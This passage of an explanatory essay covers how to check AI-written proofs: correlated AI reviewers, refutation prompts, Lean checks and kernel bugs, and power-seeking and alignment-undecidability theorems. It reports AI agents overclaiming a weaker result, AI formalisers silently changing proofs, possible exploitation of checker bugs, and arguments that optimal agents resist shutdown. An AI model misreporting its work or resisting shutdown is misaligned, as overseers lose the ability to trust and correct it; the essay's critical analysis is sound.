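Asking the same model again adds less than asking a different one. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the extra runs caught no further errors, but pooling different models raised the number caught from 71 to 91. Barkallah and colleagues also gained almost nothing by repeating the direct request on the First Proof solutions. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), three simple checking methods repeatedly accepted the same invalid proof.

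A mistake can survive many rounds of review, as happened with a recent proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. *On The Manin Constant* (2026) reports that AI agents first announced a solution, but the authors noticed that the agents had proved only a weaker statement. After more prompting, the agents produced a proof of the full conjecture. Twelve rounds of AI review found no mistake in an early version of the paper. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, lists the reviewers as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify, a different checking system that Liu helped to develop, then found a mistake while running on an older model.

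If the 12 reviews had been independent, with d = 0.3, there would have been only a 1.4 per cent chance of them all missing the error, so a shared blind spot seems more likely than bad luck. This one case can't show how often such failures happen, because people are more likely to write about the striking ones.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026) warns of the same danger when the model that proposes a lemma and the model that checks it share a mistake. The computer scientist should therefore find out whether the preprint's author used an AI model to write or check the proof. If the author has fixed every error that model could find, any that remain are ones it tends to miss, and another clean report from it would add very little evidence that the proof is correct.

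### Asking for a refutation

OSVerify separates looking for errors from judging them. It first examines the whole proof, then smaller and smaller parts, and lists everything that might be wrong. It then takes each suspected error separately and decides whether it is real and whether it is fatal. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that judging one suspected error was much easier than judging a whole proof. Given one case that deserved rejection and one that did not, the same model ranked them correctly 90 per cent of the time when judging single errors, but only 68 per cent when judging whole proofs.

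They then set the system to reject no more than 5 per cent of valid First Proof solutions. It caught 58 per cent of the invalid ones, compared with 36 per cent when the model voted on each whole proof 16 times. If the probability of a fatal error started at 0.5, a pass from OSVerify would lower it to 0.31 and a rejection would raise it to 0.92. A pass from the vote would lower it only to 0.40. These figures are rough because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same proofs, which makes the system look better than it is, and deliberately used a weak model, which makes it look worse.

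A reader can imitate this method with an ordinary chatbot. She can open a new conversation, tell the model that the proof contains a fatal error, and ask for the first false step and a small example where it fails. Then she can paste the suspected error into another new conversation and ask whether it is real.

Her first request will produce false alarms. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts designed to find errors wrongly flagged up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. Even so, she learns more from this request than from asking for the model's opinion of the paper. Suppose a model asked for its opinion approves 95 per cent of sound proofs and 80 per cent of broken ones. Its approval lowers the probability of a fatal error only from 0.5 to 0.46. Suppose the same model, asked for a refutation, finds 80 per cent of fatal errors and wrongly flags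 37 per cent of sound proofs. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.24.

A refutation also gives her something to check. In one olympiad solution that Barkallah and colleagues tested, the proof had established that a set S could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all the non-zero numbers in S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} shows that this doesn't follow, and a non-specialist can see the mistake in a minute once the model has identified the line.

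OSVerify reported mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and human experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision, so even a real error may leave a paper's main conclusions intact. *Invariant Primes in Lubin-Tate Space and Hovey-Strickland at Every Height* (2026) describes how ChatGPT checked that a method worked in one special case. Two days later, during a review of the full argument, ChatGPT found a gap in the proof of a more general theorem and suggested a repair, which the author worked into the paper.

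As with the specialists, the computer scientist should write down her own findings before she reads the model's. Alignment, a planned journal for AI alignment research, intends to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own first report, so that the AI report doesn't influence them.

### Planting errors to test the checker

Published detection rates come from other papers and other models, but the computer scientist can measure d for her own preprint. She makes ten copies and plants one fatal error in each. In one copy she might change "for some" to "for every", and in another she might reverse an inequality or treat two dependent quantities as independent. Several errors should be omissions, such as a deleted condition, because models are bad at detecting them. Then she gives each copy to the model in a new conversation, with the same request for a refutation, and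 counts how often it finds the planted error.

If it finds six out of ten, her estimate of d is 0.6, although after a test this small the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. To estimate how often the model raises false alarms, she should also give it proofs she knows are sound, perhaps from a textbook. If it reports a fatal error in one out of five of these, a clean report on the preprint would lower the probability of a fatal error from 0.5 to 0.33 (0.4/1.2).

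Her planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Litvak's first set of errors was so basic that the models found them too easily, and it needed several revisions. Any error still in the preprint has also got past its author, which her planted errors have not had to do. For a harder test, she can look for a learning theory paper whose authors later corrected a lemma, and give the model the original version. She should turn off web search first, or the model may find the correction online. Barkallah and colleagues blocked the First Proof website for the same reason.

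The test can also show her which part of the paper to pay a human to read. If the model finds the errors she planted in the routine sections but misses the two on page 31, its clean report on that page is almost no evidence that the page is correct, and she should ask her colleague to spend the two days there.

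## What does "checked in Lean" settle?

While the computer scientist is still testing her AI model, the preprint's author posts a folder of code and announces that Lean has checked the safety theorem. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write definitions, statements and proofs as code. The computer checks every step, whereas a referee might skim page 31. If the code proves the right theorem, she doesn't have to wonder how carefully anyone read the argument.

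Some proofs get such a check only years after they are announced. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, who later found the error in Babai's algorithm, announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes (11, for example, is 3 + 3 + 5). The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a verified formal version existed by 10 November 2026. AI systems can now formalise long proofs like this one by translating them into code. The company Axiom Math did so for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. It reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

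### From definitions to the kernel

Suppose an author wants Lean to check that the sum of two even numbers is even. He first defines a whole number n as even if n = k + k for some whole number k. He then translates the theorem into Lean's language. This translation, called the formal statement, is that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. To prove this, he writes m as a + a and n as b + b, and he must find a number that gives m + n when added to itself. He gives a + b, along with the rules of arithmetic that turn (a + a) + (b + b) into (a + b) + (a + b).

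Lean turns a proof into one long expression that names the rule or earlier theorem behind every step. The kernel, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, rejects the expression if any step doesn't follow. Authors usually write short commands instead of the full expression, or have an AI model write them, and other parts of Lean search for the missing steps. A bug in those parts shouldn't let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

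But the kernel doesn't check whether the author defined "even" correctly. If he had accidentally written a definition that every whole number satisfies, the sum of two "even" numbers would still be "even", and Lean would accept the proof. So a reader doesn't have to trust the proof, however long it is, but she still has to trust the statement, the definitions behind it and the checker.

In *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, a November 2026 post on the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, suggests four questions to ask when someone claims that Lean has checked a theorem. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? He recommends these tests especially for AI-generated code. The section *Validating a Lean Proof* in Lean's manual groups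 unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, which are designed to trick the reader.

### Does the formal statement match the paper?

Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. He gives a formal version that looks right at first glance:

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. The statement is therefore false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 would fix it.

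Lean compiles the faulty statement because a theorem can be stated without being proved. People would soon notice this mistake, since nobody could complete a proof. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous because Lean accepts the proof. For example, Lean accepted one author's proof of a theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" that stated only "True".

Code can also prove a real theorem that is not the paper's main one. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by its models, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Buzzard estimates that around 45 per cent came with some Lean code, though his count of 290 theorems with code is nearer 40 per cent. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra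 that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4.

Suppose a reader picks one of the 290 papers at random and, without any Lean check, gives its main theorem a 0.7 probability of being true. The probability that the code covers that theorem is 252/290, or 0.87. If she assumes that the code proves whatever it states, her estimate rises to 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.7 = 0.96. After she reads the formal statement, her estimate either rises almost to 1 or returns to 0.7, depending on whether the code covers the theorem. Buzzard warned that nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the papers, though he had no reason to expect that any would fail.

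OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error. None of them had Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But we can't estimate from three withdrawals in the first few weeks how many of the other unformalised papers are wrong.

A Lean expert can usually compare two statements quickly. The comparison is much harder when Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that human experts check, lacks the definitions that the statement needs. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Axiom Math's statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. The classification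 is a complete list of certain objects, so a wrong definition would probably make the list incomplete and the theorem false. This reasoning would not help with a definition of "safe" that is too easy to satisfy.

The computer scientist can do much of the comparison herself. She should find the main theorem in the code, trace each term back to its definition and restate the theorem in English. She can generally rely on definitions from Mathlib, but she still has to check that the author used the right ones. She should try the author's own definitions on simple cases, especially where ordinary mathematics gives no answer, because Lean may return one anyway. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of a Lean function that finds the smallest number in a set but returns 0 if the set is empty.

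Suppose the preprint's theorem is that the agent takes its last unsafe action no later than step 1,000. The code might define the last unsafe step as the smallest n such that every action after step n is safe. If an agent acts unsafely at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on forever, the set of such n is empty, and Lean returns 0. Because 0 is less than 1,000, the formal theorem holds for this agent even though it never stops acting unsafely.

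She should also ask the author to prove in Lean that at least one agent meets all of the theorem's conditions. If two conditions contradict each other, no agent can meet them, and Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about agents that do.

If the author has written hundreds of his own definitions, she needs a Lean expert to read them. AI models are a risky substitute. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, using mainly other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. In its paper, Meta claimed to have formalised 56 per cent of the target statements in one of the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through that book's statements and could not find one without a fatal error, although all of the code had passed Lean's check.

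### Does the code compile?

To compile the code, she runs Lean on all of it, which takes some computing experience but little knowledge of Lean. She should use the author's versions of Lean and Mathlib, because a newer version can stop a sound proof from compiling. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website written by AI models used Buzzard's questions to check its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled with the latest release, but the site repaired both without changing any theorem. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, yet 13 statements on the site's pages had claimed more than the files proved. This was a small site's audit of itself, but it suggests that mistakes are more likely in the description of a proof than in the proof itself.

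She should also run the code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment on her computer, since AI-generated code could in theory delete her files. Buzzard did this when Anthropic asked him to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents had produced in September 2026. The proof had 13 million lines, and his computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could not vouch for the proof until he saw it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

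Few readers have a computer with enough memory to compile the code, but they can rely on someone who does. Compiling takes no mathematical judgement, and anyone with such a computer can repeat the test, so a report that the code compiles is easier to trust than a specialist's opinion of a lemma.

### Does the code prove the theorem as stated?

A file can compile without containing a complete proof. Lean authors write "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing proof, as in the files that came with the abc announcement. Lean then fills the gap with an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. This axiom is called sorryAx, and according to Lean's manual it can be used to prove anything. An author can also add other axioms, including one that assumes the result he is supposed to prove.

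Lean keeps track of the axioms behind every proof, as the manual's chapter *Axioms* explains. To see them, the computer scientist can type "#print axioms" followed by the theorem's name. Most proofs use some or all of three standard axioms:

| Axiom | What it allows |
|---|---|
| propext | Treating two statements as equal if each implies the other |
| Classical.choice | Picking an element from any collection that is not empty |
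| Quot.sound | Treating related objects as equal after grouping them together |

She can use the list without understanding these three. If sorryAx appears, the proof is incomplete, and if any other name appears, she should ask the author or a Lean expert to explain it.

The list may not be enough if someone wrote the code to mislead her, because a Lean file can change what symbols mean. For such cases the manual recommends a program called Comparator. Somebody writes the theorem in a separate file that contains only trusted definitions and has "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then tests whether the author's code proves exactly that theorem using only permitted axioms, and a kernel rechecks the proof. A Lean expert could write the separate file for the safety theorem, and the computer scientist would then need to read only that file.

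She shouldn't rely on a screenshot. Lean's editor puts blue check marks beside a theorem to mark its proof as complete. In *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) produced these marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, using a bug in how Lean extracts pieces of text. The bug was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Exporting the proof and rechecking it in a separate program avoids relying on the editor.

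### Could the kernel be wrong?

In July 2026 the kernel itself accepted an invalid proof about the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly apply one rule, which is to halve the number if it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry".

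*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the mistake to how the kernel handled data types defined in terms of other data types. In certain cases the kernel dropped part of a definition before checking it, so someone could hide a meaningless expression in the dropped part and use it to prove "False", a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from "False", including the claim that the Collatz conjecture fails. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of "False" and reported it, and the developers posted a fix an hour later.

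The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, but the version used was a week out of date. Nanoda did check the part that the kernel had dropped, but an unrelated bug in the old version made it wrongly accept the hidden expression. Kumar believed that the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had based that part on the kernel's design, so its approval would have added no evidence.

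In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on the rival proof assistant Isabelle, preferred smaller kernels, with less in them to go wrong, to an extra checker. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and he compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that then breaks down too. Two days later de Moura reported that a search with a specialised AI model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker can help, though these mistakes turned up in a deliberate search for bugs, not in false theorems that somebody had announced.

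Lean's developers then built checkers that come with proofs of their reliability. In October 2026 de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the AI model Claude, under close human supervision, had written a kernel called con-leche and proved it consistent. This means that everything con-leche accepts is true in a matching structure in set theory. "False" is not true in any such structure, so con-leche should never accept a proof of it.

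The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. This looks circular, but a false theorem could get past con-leche only if the official kernel accepted a faulty consistency proof, the set theory behind the proof is inconsistent, or the software that turns con-leche into a running program has a bug. To guard against such a bug, the developers translated con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method.

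Set theory remains an assumption, but a mild one for most readers. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradictions exactly when standard set theory is free of them after adding the assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible" sets, which are too large for the usual axioms to produce. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that Lean and this extended set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A theorem about an agent that chooses among finitely many actions at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on could usually be written as such a statement.

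The computer scientist can run the official kernel and the extra ones with a single command, `lake check --paranoid`, in Lean 4.35.0 or later. She would need an expert only if the kernels disagreed or the project was too large for them. An honest author is very unlikely to trigger a bug like the one behind the Collatz proof, because triggering it required sending a definition straight to the kernel and bypassing Lean's ordinary checks. Breitner (2026), who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

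### The Riemann hypothesis

The new kernels soon had a major test in the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof had 17 million lines in 175,187 files, too many for anyone to read before forming an opinion.

But the formal statement takes only two lines, and it was already in Mathlib. In words, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The excluded numbers −2, −4, −6, ... are the "trivial" zeros, which mathematicians already understood. The statement has n + 1 where a textbook might have n because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no ordinary value there, but Lean has to assign it one.

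Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted his results within hours in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, went through Buzzard's four questions and certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

| Question | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Used Mathlib's definition | Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it |
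| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Compared the statements with two programs and listed the axioms | Exact match, and only the three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Ran several kernels on an exported copy | All accepted it |

The exported copy contained only the finished proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with the kernels. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one of the proof's data types. Sutherland noted that this was not a rejection, and a newer version of con-leche accepted the proof.

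Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo and got the same result (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines in its compact version. Rubinstein ran six kernels on it, and all six accepted it.

The Riemann hypothesis is therefore proved, though few people, if any, yet understand the whole argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released only a four-page note with the code, not a paper. Rubinstein has since drafted a 265-page explanation with the help of AI models. The draft depends on 13 hypotheses it does not prove, but the Lean proof does not have these gaps.

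Some researchers think a proof is worth much less if nobody has absorbed it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called OpenAI's 722 manuscripts "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They had argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and they fear that a flood of unreadable proofs will use up the attention this requires. Their concern matters a great deal to people who hope to learn from a proof, and it is a good reason to want explanations, but not to doubt a theorem that has passed all four of Buzzard's tests.

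The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes a different objection in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying them. The computer scientist would also rely on other people's software and reports. But unlike a specialist's judgement of page 31, the Lean check is something she can repeat herself, using kernels that different people wrote.

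### The prose proof beside the Lean proof

Authors often publish a prose proof and Lean code together, and readers may assume that the code confirms the prose. Bastounis and colleagues argue that it may confirm only the theorem. They tried this with a simple theorem: if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that relied on this factorisation:

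p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0 the right-hand side is −1, but p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), a square times a factor that is nonnegative when x ≥ −1. They asked ChatGPT to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It found the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

This can easily happen when an AI system formalises a proof, because the system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the formal statement. The system may therefore repair an error in the original proof or switch to another method without reporting the change. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) gives an example from Euclid, who proved that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. A valid Lean proof reflects the triangle onto itself and uses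 none of Euclid's steps. The paper calls a formal proof faithful only if each step corresponds to a particular sentence of the original, in the same order and with the same assumptions.

Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI had released a paper and Lean code proving that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5, so it assumes more than the lemma does. The code also replaces the paper's bound on a pressure term with a different one, proved by a different method.

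These differences do not undermine OpenAI's theorem, because the code proves it with the weaker lemma. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the prose proof is wrong, but they argue that the prose still needs ordinary peer review. For instance, someone who cites the paper's stronger form of Lemma 8.6 is relying on a result that the code does not confirm.

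They also prove that no AI system could translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their proof uses definitions such as "the smallest n for which this equation has no solution". Such an n may not exist, and no program can always determine whether it does. The result rules out a perfect translator but does not show how often a good one makes mistakes on ordinary papers. The Navier–Stokes comparison is more useful to a reader checking a particular paper.

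Some researchers avoid part of the problem by starting with the code. For *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026), a paper on a well-known collection of group theory problems, an AI system called Aristotle first found proofs in Lean. The team reports that it then rewrote them in ordinary prose and sent both versions to the collection's editors, the people who had posed the problems, and reviewers. The prose could still contain mistakes, but people had read it and checked the code.

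If the computer scientist needs only the safety theorem, she can rely on it once the formal statement is right and the kernels have accepted the proof, even if page 31 contains a mistake, though the theorem may not be enough to make the plant safe. If she wants to reuse the central lemma, for example to extend the theorem to equipment that wears out, she should find that lemma in the code and compare its conditions with those in the paper. ChatGPT took a little over three minutes to point out each of the two Navier–Stokes mismatches, though Bastounis and colleagues found the manual checking slow and delicate. If the lemma isn't in the code, a person still has to check page 31 carefully.

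## If the theorem is correct, does the safety conclusion follow?

Even if Lean has confirmed the safety theorem, the computer scientist still has to decide whether it applies to her plant. Lean can't check that, because nothing in the code refers to a real valve.

AI safety papers often prove a theorem about an idealised agent and then draw a conclusion about the AI systems that companies train. A reader can ask four questions to check whether the conclusion follows. Does the paper state a precise theorem? Do the theorem's defined terms mean the same thing in the conclusion? Do its assumptions hold for trained systems? If it is about the long run or the worst case, can we infer anything from it about what happens in practice?

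The computer scientist's preprint contains a precise theorem. But "safe" might mean only that the pressure stays below 5 bar, which doesn't rule out a leak, and the proof might assume that the agent's surroundings never change. The theorem might also allow up to 400,000 unsafe actions before the agent has learned what to avoid. An agent that acts once a minute could then act unsafely every minute for nine months without contradicting the theorem. It may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem is no reason to expect that.

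### A choice between one outcome and two

Many AI safety researchers expect advanced AI systems to seek power, because resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal. They call this idea instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues gave it a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), which NeurIPS accepted in 2021.

A small example shows the core of the argument. An agent must choose between two doors. If it takes the left door, somebody switches it off, and nothing else can happen. The right door leads to two rooms, A and B, and the agent can stay for good in whichever it prefers. Each of the three outcomes has a reward, a number that measures how well it serves the agent's goal. If we know nothing about the goal, we might draw the three rewards independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each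 outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. Two of the three outcomes are behind the right door, so that door is the best choice with probability 2/3. If there were 99 rooms behind it, the probability would be 0.99.

The theorems do not require random rewards. Any three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the right door is best in the other four. In general, shutdown can't be best in more than half of the assignments. If shutdown is best in an assignment, swapping its reward with room A's makes the right door best. Different starting assignments give different results after the swap, so the right door is best in at least as many assignments as shutdown.

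Turner and colleagues prove results like this for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Roughly, if the possible futures after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many arrangements of the rewards. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave, so agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player who dies is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player still has thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's own score.

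The tendency also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that cares only about its next reward is as likely to prefer the room with fewer options as the one with more.

### What "power" and "most" mean

These theorems are precise, but two of the words in them have special meanings. The power of a state s is an average, taken over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from there:

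power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can earn from s onwards. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one reward. A state from which the agent can go to either of two rooms and stay there has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two rewards.

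Power in this sense means being well placed to achieve a goal, whatever the goal is. Someone who learns to drive gains some power without disempowering anyone. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent might seek power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when power-seeking agents would disempower others.

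An action that gives more power is not always the better choice, even within the model. In another of the paper's examples, one action lets the agent settle in any of three places, while another leads to only two of them, but by a shorter route. The first action gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only if the third place has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/3.

"Most" here means most of the ways to arrange the rewards, counting every arrangement equally. Companies don't choose an AI system's goals by picking an arrangement at random. If the designers of the agent with two doors give it 10 for shutdown and 2 and 1 for the rooms, the left door is best. The theorem is still true, since four of the six arrangements of 10, 2 and 1 favour the right door, but the designers chose one of the other two. Turner and colleagues also noted that designers usually try to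 specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

To conclude that trained AI systems will seek power over people, a reader needs at least four more premises:

- The systems pursue goals in much the way that an optimal policy pursues reward.
- Training does not steer them towards goals that make shutdown acceptable.
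- Keeping their options open involves taking control away from humans.
- They are willing to take that control at great cost to everyone else.

If a reader gives each of four premises a probability of 0.7, assuming the ones before it are true, the probability that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, even if the theorem is certain. The safety conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

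Turner and colleagues acknowledged part of this gap. They warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. But they also wrote that agents maximising average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them if they could, and conjectured that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

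Thorstad thinks the missing premises are the hard part. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also objects to the counting argument with an example in which the left door leads to Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep. With ten such states on the left and two rooms on the right, the same calculation gives a probability of 10/12, or 0.83, that the left door is best. If the theorem predicts behaviour, designers could make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. But a sensible agent would probably treat all ten states as much the same. In that case their rewards are not independent, and the number of states behind a door is a poor guide to which door the agent will choose, including when a door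 leads to a single shutdown state.

His evidence that training will produce good goals is weaker. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person a tumour in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what it would do as an agent with a long task and real tools.

Turner himself became one of the critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blamed the widespread belief that reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, produces systems that try to maximise reward. He argued that the reward mainly controls how strongly each update reinforces what the network has just done, so a network can acquire habits that earned reward in training without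 aiming at reward. He listed the 2019 paper and its sequel as irrelevant counting arguments. He did not retract the mathematics, and he has written that he is still proud of the first paper.

The post includes a test of whether counting arguments also lead to false predictions. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 sums of two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every rule that fits the 992 gets most of the others wrong. Someone who counted rules would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it got them right. Training evidently does not pick at random among the rules that fit. One reply to the post objected that the best-known defenders of counting arguments never meant to count rules this way.

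Other researchers still find the idealised analysis informative. One compared it to the equations of orbital mechanics, which leave out some errors, and argued that if an AI design would be dangerous even with perfect learning, we shouldn't hope that imperfect learning will make it safe, just as nobody hopes that errors in the equations will get a rocket to the moon. Another replied that some systems search directly for the actions with the highest reward, as game-playing programs like AlphaGo do when they look ahead, and predicted that future AI would work more like this. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli also extended the theorems to agents that are far from optimal, including some that sample a few plans at random and pick the best.

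The comparison with rockets would be more convincing if training differed from the ideal only by random errors. But companies train models on human writing and can reward them for accepting correction, which may push them consistently towards the left door. The theorems are more useful as a warning to designers that, if nothing in an agent's goal or training favours shutdown, there are usually more ways for it to prefer staying on than shutting down. We have to study trained systems to learn how often real training does favour shutdown.

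### One test for every program

Other papers use computability theory, the study of what programs can work out, to argue that nobody can verify whether an AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what its designers intend. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. These arguments start from Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, extends this result to every non-trivial question about what programs compute, meaning any question whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

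To apply this to safety, call a controller safe if it never opens the red valve. Suppose somebody has a checker that reads any controller's code and always reports correctly whether it is safe. They could use it to solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program X and any input w.
2. Write a controller that simulates X on w without touching the valves. If the simulation ever stops, the controller opens the red valve.
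3. Give the controller's code to the checker, without running it.
4. If the checker reports "unsafe", X stops on w. If it reports "safe", X runs forever.

This would work for every X and w, which Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof in an appendix. A program that runs forever produces no output, so the proof must account for whether such a program has the property in question. If the property is safety, it does, because a controller that waits forever never opens the valve. The controller in the proof must therefore misbehave when X stops.

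The short proof in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) has a gap. It uses a program that is meant to have the desired property if another program, X, stops, and to lack it if X doesn't. But if X never stops, the first program never does anything, so the proof works only for properties that a program lacks when it does nothing. Swapping the two cases fixes the proof for the other properties, and Rice's theorem doesn't depend on this version of the proof.

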